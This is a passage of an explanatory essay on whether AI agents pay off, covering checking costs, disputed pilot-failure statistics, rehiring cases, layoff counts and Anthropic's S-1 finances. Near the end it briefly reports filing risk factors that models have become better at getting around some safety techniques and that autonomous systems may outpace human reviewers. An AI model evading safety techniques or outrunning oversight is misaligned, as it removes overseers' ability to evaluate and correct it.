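For a lawyer, reading a contract closely enough to notice a missing clause can take nearly as long as drafting it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lawyer charges $400 to draft a contract and $300 to check a draft, and that an uncaught error costs $5,000. If the agent's success rate, the share of errors caught and the $2 cost of a run are the same as before, using the agent costs $431 in total, which is more than the $400 for having the lawyer draft the contract. If software that highlights every change from a standard contract cut the cost of checking to $100, the total would fall to $231.

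Fasken, a Canadian law firm, helped develop Legora's agent system and has since rolled it out to nearly 1,000 lawyers (Wilbur, 2026, *How Fasken helped build Legora’s AI tool it now uses firmwide*). The firm evidently considers the system worth having, but the rollout doesn't show how much work each lawyer gives it or how long they spend checking the results.

According to Law360's *As Law Firms Race To Adopt AI, Cost Concerns Grow*, law firms feel pressure to adopt AI before their competitors do but struggle to use expensive tools cost-effectively. The Information's *‘Skeptical’ Lawyers Highlight Growing Pains of AI Agents* reports that many executives expect office workers, especially those who aren't software engineers, to need time to learn to use the latest tools well. A 2026 survey may therefore underestimate what the same agents could do for people with more practice.

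One lawyer's experience shows how checking work with AI can waste time or introduce errors. Yule Guttenbeil asks AI to attack his strongest documents to find their weak points before an opponent does. In *Hallucinated scepticism*, Guttenbeil (2026) writes that almost every time, the AI invents weak points instead of finding real ones. An experienced lawyer can dismiss the false criticisms, though that takes time. Someone without legal training might rewrite a sound clause and make it worse. This is one person's account and he gives no error rate, but it suggests that a company should measure a checking agent's false alarms as well as the errors it catches.

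### The 95% figure and Gartner's forecast

One older claim still used to argue that agents don't pay off is that 95% of companies' AI pilot projects fail. Many newspapers and websites reported this figure in August 2025, citing researchers at MIT. Technology shares fell sharply that week, and Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, attributed the fall to the finding. He added that the reasons the researchers gave for the failures had less to do with the technology itself.

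The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025). Between January and June 2025 they reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. They called their findings preliminary. Leaders who attend such conferences may not be typical of business leaders, and public announcements rarely include enough accounting to show whether a project made money.

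The bigger problem is that the 95% counts companies that never ran a pilot as failures. Wiblin points out that 80% of the companies surveyed had never piloted a custom AI tool. Of those that had, a quarter reported success within six months. Out of 100 companies, then, 80 didn't try, 15 tried without success in that time, and five succeeded. Among companies that ran a pilot, the failure rate was 75%, which is still high, but the 25% success rate is five times what the headline suggested.

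Other critics questioned the definition of success. BigDATAwire objected that the researchers hardly explained how they calculated the figure, and that they counted a pilot as a failure if it brought some benefit but no lasting gain in profit. Goedecke noted that the 95% applies only to AI tools built for particular tasks, not to general ones such as ChatGPT, which many employees believed were helping them. He also argued that about 95% of difficult company IT projects fail anyway. If so, AI would be no worse than other software, but his figure needs evidence as much as the one he was criticising. Futuriom, in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025), called the data messy and wondered whether the report was marketing.

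Even if the figure was accurate, it described projects from before mid-2025, when agents were much weaker. It also measured whether projects made money, so it couldn't show that language models had reached a computational limit. A pilot can fail, for example, because nobody connected the tool to the customer database.

The other claim is a forecast by Gartner (2025), which predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor control of risks. The announcement gives no count of cancelled projects, and its only survey data concern investment. In a poll of 3,412 people at a webinar, 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agents and 42% said it had invested cautiously. Gartner also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did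 so, and that the others had renamed older products such as chatbots. Some of the projects Gartner expects companies to cancel may therefore not involve an agent.

Gartner partly blamed the technology. Its analyst Anushree Verma said that the models of 2025 couldn't achieve complex business goals on their own or follow subtle instructions over long periods. Developers have since replaced those models, and she didn't suggest that a mathematical limit caused their shortcomings.

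Nobody can check the forecast until the end of 2027. In the meantime, companies have been cautious about giving agents full independence. Gartner (2025) reported in September that just 15% of managers responsible for business software were considering fully autonomous agents, and that most managers didn't expect agents to replace workers in the next few years. Gartner (2026) also predicted in May that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or shut down autonomous agents after an incident exposes gaps in their controls. Demoting an agent is much milder than cancelling it, because a company that no longer lets an agent send payments may still save money by having it prepare them.

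A company can also profit from a set of pilots even if it cancels most of them. Suppose it runs ten at $50,000 each, cancels six, and saves $200,000 a year from each of the other four. It recovers the full $500,000 in less than eight months.

### Companies that hired people back

Landymore described companies disappointed by the agents that replaced their staff, without naming any or giving figures. Some real cases resemble his description, but they don't support his suggested explanation that the agents hallucinated too much.

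Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is the best-known example. It cut its workforce by 22% during 2024 and then announced a recruitment drive in May 2025, according to Wilkins's earlier Futurism article, *Companies That Replaced Humans With AI Are Realizing Their Mistake*. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts...*, reports that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted the company had gone too far in relying on a chatbot to cut costs. Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) describes a Swedish financial technology company, apparently Klarna, that rehired some customer service staff because customers still wanted to be able to reach a person. Even a chatbot that never made a false statement wouldn't have met that need.

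An AI agent can save a company money on the work it handles, even if the company still needs people for the rest. Commonwealth Bank of Australia decided in 2025 to cut 45 customer service jobs because of AI, then reversed the decision and called it an error. Information Age also reports that IBM rehired some workers after its software couldn't handle tasks that needed empathy or subjective judgement. But IBM kept using the software. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that IBM's human resources agent answers 94% of staff queries while the company triples its graduate hiring.

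Ford, by contrast, was using AI to check the quality of its vehicles, and in June 2026 it said that the tools hadn't performed as expected. Bussewitz reports that Ford had "hired or promoted" 350 veterans. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) adds that this took three years and that many, but not all, were former employees. Illingworth's account, in which Ford let its veteran engineers go and put 350 of them back on quality that June, is therefore too simple.

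Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had wrongly assumed that giving an AI its design requirements would be enough to get a high-quality product. By his explanation, the AI was missing knowledge. For example, an engineer who remembers which seal leaked on an earlier model can check for the same fault, but an AI can't get that from requirements that don't mention it. Ford still uses AI alongside the engineers, and Poon called it “a fantastic tool”, as quoted in The National CIO Review's *Companies That Bet Big on AI Are Having Second Thoughts*.

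These cases show that some companies regretted replacing people, but not how many. Surveys give larger numbers, though some come from businesses with something to sell. Information Age reports on a survey by Robert Half, a recruitment firm that earns money when companies hire. It covered hiring managers in the US and Canada who had cut a role mainly because of AI. Just under a third had later hired for the same or a similar job, most often because AI needed more supervision and quality control than expected. In terms of the formula, these companies had underestimated c. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) cites several studies in which about a third of companies either rehired or regretted the cuts.

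In another survey, SHL, which sells hiring tests, questioned 2,036 working adults in the US and the UK. SmarterArticles reports that 19.1% of the Americans said an employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them to return. That is hard to believe, because it would be more than 30 million people if applied to the whole American workforce. The respondents may have been an unusual group, or may have counted a change of duties as being replaced.

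Forecasts have also been reported as facts. In June 2025 Gartner (2025) predicted that half of the organisations planning large cuts to customer service staff would drop those plans by 2027. In its poll of 163 customer service leaders, 95% planned to keep human staff in order to decide what role AI should have. Wilkins combined the two and wrote that half of the 163 had said they would abandon their plans.

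Betsy Summers, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, gave Bussewitz a more general explanation for the reversals. Companies often don't know all the work their employees do, because much of it isn't in any job description. A receptionist may notice that a regular visitor is upset and quietly warn the manager. A company that buys software to greet visitors and issue badges will notice this work only after the receptionist has left, when it is too late to include it in the comparison.

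### Counting layoffs

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Lichtenberg's December article. The count includes only announced layoffs, so it leaves out jobs that companies never advertised and teams that shrank as people left. In June, Goldman used its own model to estimate that AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by a net of about 11,000 jobs a month, more than twice the average number of announced cuts.

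A company can also cite AI as a reason for job cuts when no agent has taken over the work. Some of the companies Bussewitz lists cut jobs to free up money for developing or installing AI. Andy Challenger, whose firm keeps its own count of job cuts, said in April that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, the money for those jobs was going to AI. Blaming AI may also sound better to shareholders than blaming poor sales.

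The count also can't show whether companies were right to make the cuts. If one insurer replaces 100 clerks with agents that work well, and another replaces 100 with agents that drive away half its customers, each adds 100 to the total. The total doesn't fall if the second insurer rehires its clerks.

Monthly job cuts attributed to AI fell from a record 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, the lowest of the year, according to Challenger's firm. Companies may have become disappointed with agents or already made the cuts they wanted. They may also have started giving other reasons, since market and economic conditions overtook AI as the most common explanation for the year's job cuts. In November, Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reported that Goldman still expected the wave to come later.

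Goldman finds that industries with more AI use have had weaker job growth outside manufacturing, and it sees a drag on employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, warns against blaming automation for all of this, because there is still little evidence that generative AI makes workplaces more productive. He cites a report by the workplace analytics company ActivTrak, which found that people who use AI on the job work 90 minutes a day longer than those who don't. But people with too much to do have more reason to try AI, so the long hours may have come first.

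### Vishal Sikka's advice to companies

On 19 February 2026, Vishal Sikka spoke at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He was far more enthusiastic about AI than readers of the January headlines about his paper might expect. He said people who know what they are doing with AI are “astonishingly effective”, according to the transcript in dig.watch's *Keynote-Vishal Sikka* (2026).

Sikka's main example was a friend from Stanford who runs a large public service. Fifteen engineers had built it in nine months, and the friend rebuilt it alone in 14 days with an AI coding tool. Sikka put the improvement at more than 250 times, which is about right counting every calendar day, since 15 people working for nine months is roughly 4,100 days of work. ANI's *Being effective with AI requires understanding its limitations* (2026) gives the time as four days, but that would make the improvement about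 1,000 times, which doesn't match Sikka's figure.

The friend had unusual advantages. Sikka called him a genius and said not everyone gets such a gain. The service already existed, so the friend knew what it had to do and could compare the new version with the old. In the formula's terms, he had an easy check that caught many errors. An employee who asks an agent for a program nobody has written before has to work out what a correct result would be.

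Sikka also told the audience that hallucination is one of the main obstacles to companies using AI. He saw a large gap between language models and the people who might use them at work, and said that whoever closes it with correct, verifiable systems can create a lot of value. He described his company's product as “a layer that sits above the language models” and ensures correctness, which is close to what he told Wired about building components around a model. He was advising businesses on how to use AI, not warning them to avoid it.

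Vianai, the company Sikka founded and runs, sells software that checks a language model's answers. He therefore benefits if companies believe that models are unreliable on their own and that additional software can make them reliable. His commercial interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence, but the gaps in the paper's proof would exist without that interest, and such software may work well even though its seller profits from it.

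His other example in the speech shows what that evidence would have to include. After a supplier closed its factories in one country, a home goods distributor used Vianai's product to simulate its options and within days decided to leave that country entirely. The customer told Sikka that the decision would previously have taken a year and expensive consultants. That is a large saving on a and H, but the speed doesn't show that the decision was correct, and the cost of leaving a country by mistake could be many times greater than the saving. Before buying such a product, a company could test it on old decisions whose results it knows and count how many of the bad ones the software would have caught.

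## What investors in AI agents are betting on

Investors in AI have made different bets, though the dead-end argument concludes that they will lose their money along with the companies that buy agents. A shareholder in a chip maker gains when agents use more computing, even if the agents waste it. A shareholder in a payroll software company may lose if agents work well. A limit on what a model can compute in a single pass therefore matters much more to some investors than to others, and some would profit from it.

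### Developers that sell agents

Investors in an AI developer make money if customers eventually pay more for its models than it spends on running them, training new ones and employing its staff. The most detailed public figures are in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed on 26 October when it applied to sell shares to the public, and in an amendment it filed a week later.

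Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion in the same months of 2025, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The company still made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Anthropic attributed the loss to $5.0 billion spent on computing under short-term contracts, which costs far more than computing reserved years ahead, and $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching donations, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Without the donation charges, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

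It is harder to tell how much of the revenue comes from agents. In the first nine months of 2026, customers who pay by usage supplied 79% of it and subscribers 21%, according to the research firm Sacra's *Anthropic*, but both groups use chatbots as well as agents. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* reports that revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached a rate of $1 billion a year in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026. Those figures are old, since Anthropic's total quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026.

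More than 11,900 businesses each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September, and together they supplied 74% of its revenue. The models they paid for can do only a limited amount of computation in a single pass. If a task needs more than one pass, a developer can sell the customer a longer run.

Competition is a more immediate threat. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Spellbook, a contract-review company, reportedly moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began selling a rival legal product (Sacra). Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its own model on top of a free one from the Chinese company Moonshot.

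Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, calling the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". So far, lower prices have cost Anthropic less than that suggests. The company estimated that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, while everything else added about $6 billion.

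### Longer runs and larger bills

If agents get around the Sikkas' limit by making more passes, their owners have to buy more tokens, which raises both demand for computing and the customer's cost per task. The limit could therefore help companies that sell computing, although the January coverage treated it as bad news for the AI industry.

Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million tokens written, according to Sacra. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 tokens at each step and, before each new step, rereads everything it has written. Over n steps, it writes 1,000 · n tokens and reads 1,000 · n(n − 1)/2. A task of 50 steps costs $5.90, and a task of 100 steps costs $21.80, about 3.7 times as much.

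Anthropic charges less for text that the model has already processed. If processing it again cost a tenth of the normal price, the tasks would cost about $1.67 and $4.34, so the longer one would still cost 2.6 times as much.

For a company using an agent, the most important comparison is with the cost of having a person do the task. In the earlier invented example, where a person cost $40 per task and an uncaught error cost $500, the agent was worth using as long as a run cost less than $21.10. At full token prices, a run of the 50-step task would cost well under that amount, and a run of the 100-step task slightly over it. But a task with twice as many steps may also take a person twice as long. If the person costs $80, the company can pay up to $55.70 for a run. Agents become unprofitable on hard tasks only when the cost of tokens grows faster than the cost of a person's time.

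Tools can reduce demand for AI chips. Writing out the 32,767 moves of the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi takes about 330,000 tokens, which would cost about $6.55 at the Opus price. Writing a program that prints the moves takes fewer than 5,000 tokens, or about 10 cents, and the program can run on a computer without an AI chip. Investors in AI chips therefore gain when agents reason at length, but may lose when agents write short programs instead.

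Heavy use doesn't prove that customers are getting their money's worth either. An AI consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. The developer can record that spending as revenue but can't expect it to recur.

### Data centres and chips

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 on buildings, chips and other lasting equipment, according to company forecasts collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

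| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | More than $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |

Between July and September, the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft's October forecast was $5 billion lower than its July forecast, but the company said this was because other firms had delivered capacity late, not because demand was weak.

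The equipment has to earn back its cost before it wears out or better chips make it uncompetitive. If $730 billion of equipment lasts six years, its owners need about $122 billion a year to recover the price, before paying for electricity or staff. If it lasts four years, they need about $183 billion a year. These figures are rough, because buildings last longer than chips and some of Amazon's spending goes on warehouses. Even if agents work well, investors can still lose money if better chips arrive sooner than expected.

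Late-October results gave the companies some support. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Microsoft both reported strong growth in their cloud businesses (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*). Chittum called demand for AI “hot” and the spending on it “monstrous” (2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Cloud customers pay for computing whether or not an agent completes its task. They also use data centres for chatbots, training models and ordinary software, so if agents failed, only part of the demand would disappear.

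Some of that demand comes from developers' spending commitments. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, under contracts that run as late as 2045. Its customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue by the end of September. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, points out that Anthropic may have to pay for capacity it doesn't use, while many of its customers can leave at short notice.

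The payments also rise. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026 and about $447.5 billion in total is due before 2031, which leaves an average of about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue equals $68 billion a year. It would have to grow about 11% a quarter to reach $116 billion a year by the end of 2027, and that would cover only these commitments, not staff or other costs. That is much slower than the latest quarter's 47% growth, but the contracts leave little room for a year in which customers cut back.

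### Borrowing for data centres

Investors who lend for data centres also need the revenue to arrive on time. A company that borrows $10 billion at 6% owes $600 million in interest each year. If its customers arrive two years late, it will have paid $1.2 billion in interest before earning anything.

Rising infrastructure costs have forced some of the largest AI spenders to raise more money from investors, while Microsoft still generates plenty of cash, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026).

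Some companies also finance their own customers. Google has invested in Anthropic, which has agreed to pay at least $121.3 billion for Google's cloud services. If Anthropic's customers stopped paying, Google could lose the value of its investment and a large cloud customer.

A developer could end up with too much debt even if its agent worked perfectly. Local opposition to data centres is another risk that doesn't depend on what agents can do. Anthropic warned in its filing that regulators might respond to this opposition with new requirements or charges (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). A restriction on building would hurt companies that need more capacity, but it would make existing data centres more valuable if demand stayed strong.

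No investor or analyst appears to have publicly cited the Sikka paper as a reason for selling shares in AI companies, though some may have sold because of it without saying so. Investors do sometimes react to research, as they did in August 2025 to the claim that 95% of AI pilots fail.

### Software and outsourcing firms

Within weeks of the first articles about the Sikka paper, which argues that AI agents are limited in what they can do, shares in many established software companies fell because investors feared that agents could replace those companies' products. At the end of January 2026, Anthropic released add-ons that let its Cowork agent do legal, sales and finance work. In the first days of February, investors sold shares in companies whose products or staff already did such work. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, lost more than a tenth of its value in a day.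 Infosys, the Indian outsourcing company that Vishal Sikka ran from 2014 to 2017, also fell.

The main fear at the time was that agents would replace these companies' products. Investors who thought agents were mathematically incapable of office work would have had no reason to sell on that news. Share prices fall for several reasons at once, and some software shares were already expensive, but the timing and the companies affected fit the fear of being replaced by agents.

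Agents can reduce a software company's revenue without replacing its software. Suppose a customer pays $50 a month for each of 1,000 employees who use a program, or $600,000 a year. If agents allow 600 employees to do the same work, the bill falls to $360,000. Outsourcing firms that charge by the hour have a similar problem. Sacra mentions an insurance process that the consultancy PwC reportedly cut from ten weeks to ten days. An outsourcing firm that sped up its work that much would have far fewer hours to bill, and would lose revenue unless it charged for the result or found more work.

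Investors who buy shares in such companies are betting that the companies can change what they charge for before this happens. The limit on what a model can do in a single pass helps these companies because it makes agents depend on other software. An agent that can't reliably calculate a payroll by generating text has to call payroll software, and one that needs a customer's order history has to query the database that holds it. The software company can then charge for each request the agent makes.

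This protection isn't complete, because an agent can also write a replacement for a simple program. Building a small tool to track holiday requests may soon cost less than subscribing to one. Replacing a payroll system is harder, since someone has to keep up with changes in tax law and take responsibility for mistakes. A software company's prospects depend more on whether customers would trust a substitute than on how much computation its product performs.

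### Companies that sell checks

Vianai and Harmonic sell software that checks or constrains what a language model produces. Their investors need agents to be useful enough that companies buy them, but unreliable enough that companies also pay for checks. The Sikkas' theorem would help this business if it were correct and customers believed it. Their corollary would be less welcome to a supplier whose checks rely on another language model.

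In the earlier example, the agent succeeded 85% of the time, the check caught 90% of its errors, an uncaught error cost $500, and a person charged $40 to redo a task. Compared with running the agent unchecked, the check saved an average of

0.15 × 0.9 × ($500 − $40) = $62.10

per task, before its own cost of $6. If a better model succeeded 99% of the time, the saving would fall to $4.14, and the check would no longer be worth buying. If an uncaught error cost $5,000, the check would still save $44.64 per task with the better model.

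Companies that sell tools for checking agents' work are safest where mistakes are expensive, as in bank payments or chip design. They also compete with the developers of the agents. If Anthropic or OpenAI includes a good checking tool in the price of an agent, customers have little reason to buy a separate one. A checking company could therefore lose its market even if models always made some errors.

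### Full autonomy and general intelligence

When Gizmodo's writer described a bet with poor odds, he meant the AI companies' largest ambition, and Anthropic has that ambition. Franzen writes that the company aims to run millions of copies of Claude on assignments that last for weeks, a “country of geniuses in a data center”. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic's central plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Rijo reports that Anthropic wrote in the amendment that it “may imminently meet” its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI.

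This bet pays off only if agents can do long, open-ended work with few people checking it. The N² · d limit on computation in a single pass doesn't rule that out, because an agent can spread weeks of work over millions of passes. Agents' weaker results on research and other work that no program can check are better evidence against the bet, though those results may improve.

Most of the risks that reporters picked out of Anthropic's filing concern agents that do too much. Ortutay quotes a warning that AI could advance “beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models”. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic also warned that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

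Less dramatic failures could be expensive too. Anthropic told investors that human reviewers might be unable to keep up with autonomous systems, and that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the company using it. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) had described this kind of legal risk a month before the filing. If an agent orders $3 million of steel when its owner needed $300,000 worth, a court may have to decide who pays. Such decisions matter more to developers as their agents become able to do more without permission.

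Investors in a developer don't necessarily need general intelligence to make money, though. In May, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. If it eventually became an ordinary large company worth 25 times its annual profit, it would need to earn about $39 billion a year to justify that price. At its latest adjusted profit margin of 15%, which excludes staff pay in shares and the donation charges, that would take annual revenue of about $257 billion, or 3.8 times its third-quarter rate. Agents that do routine office work under supervision could conceivably supply that much growth. At a higher share price, investors would need more growth or a better margin.

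### Sceptics and optimists

The strongest sceptical case is that even if agents succeed and AI becomes extremely useful, it could also become cheap, with most of the benefit going to the companies that use it. Customers can already move work between Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the free Chinese models, which is a risk for a developer that has promised to buy computing until 2045 and can't easily back out. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. People eventually used the cable, but by then many of those companies had gone bankrupt.

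Sceptics can also point out that only five customers supplied about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Ortutay names SpaceX and Microsoft among its important customers, and Microsoft sells its own AI products. If one of these companies changed supplier, Anthropic would still owe the same amount for its data centres.

The evidence on demand so far favors the optimists. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total, even after accounting for those who left. Customers outside the largest five supplied 79% of third-quarter revenue, so the growth isn't confined to a few large customers. Anthropic's operations also generated a net $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of the year, according to Sacra. The company has $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and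 available credit, more than twice what its commitments require over the next 12 months.

The weakness in this evidence is that it measures customers' spending rather than their gains. A company that expands from a small trial to its whole workforce can easily spend nine times as much before anyone knows whether the agents save money. Customers can expand this way only once, and some are already moving routine work to cheaper models.

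The sceptics' case includes a technical limit only if they claim that agents will always need close supervision on open-ended work. That need would mainly hurt investors counting on full autonomy. The optimists also make a technical assumption when they expect models to keep improving fast enough to justify new data centres. The two sides otherwise disagree about whether prices will fall faster than use grows, which developers will keep their customers, and whether the revenue will arrive before the debts are due.
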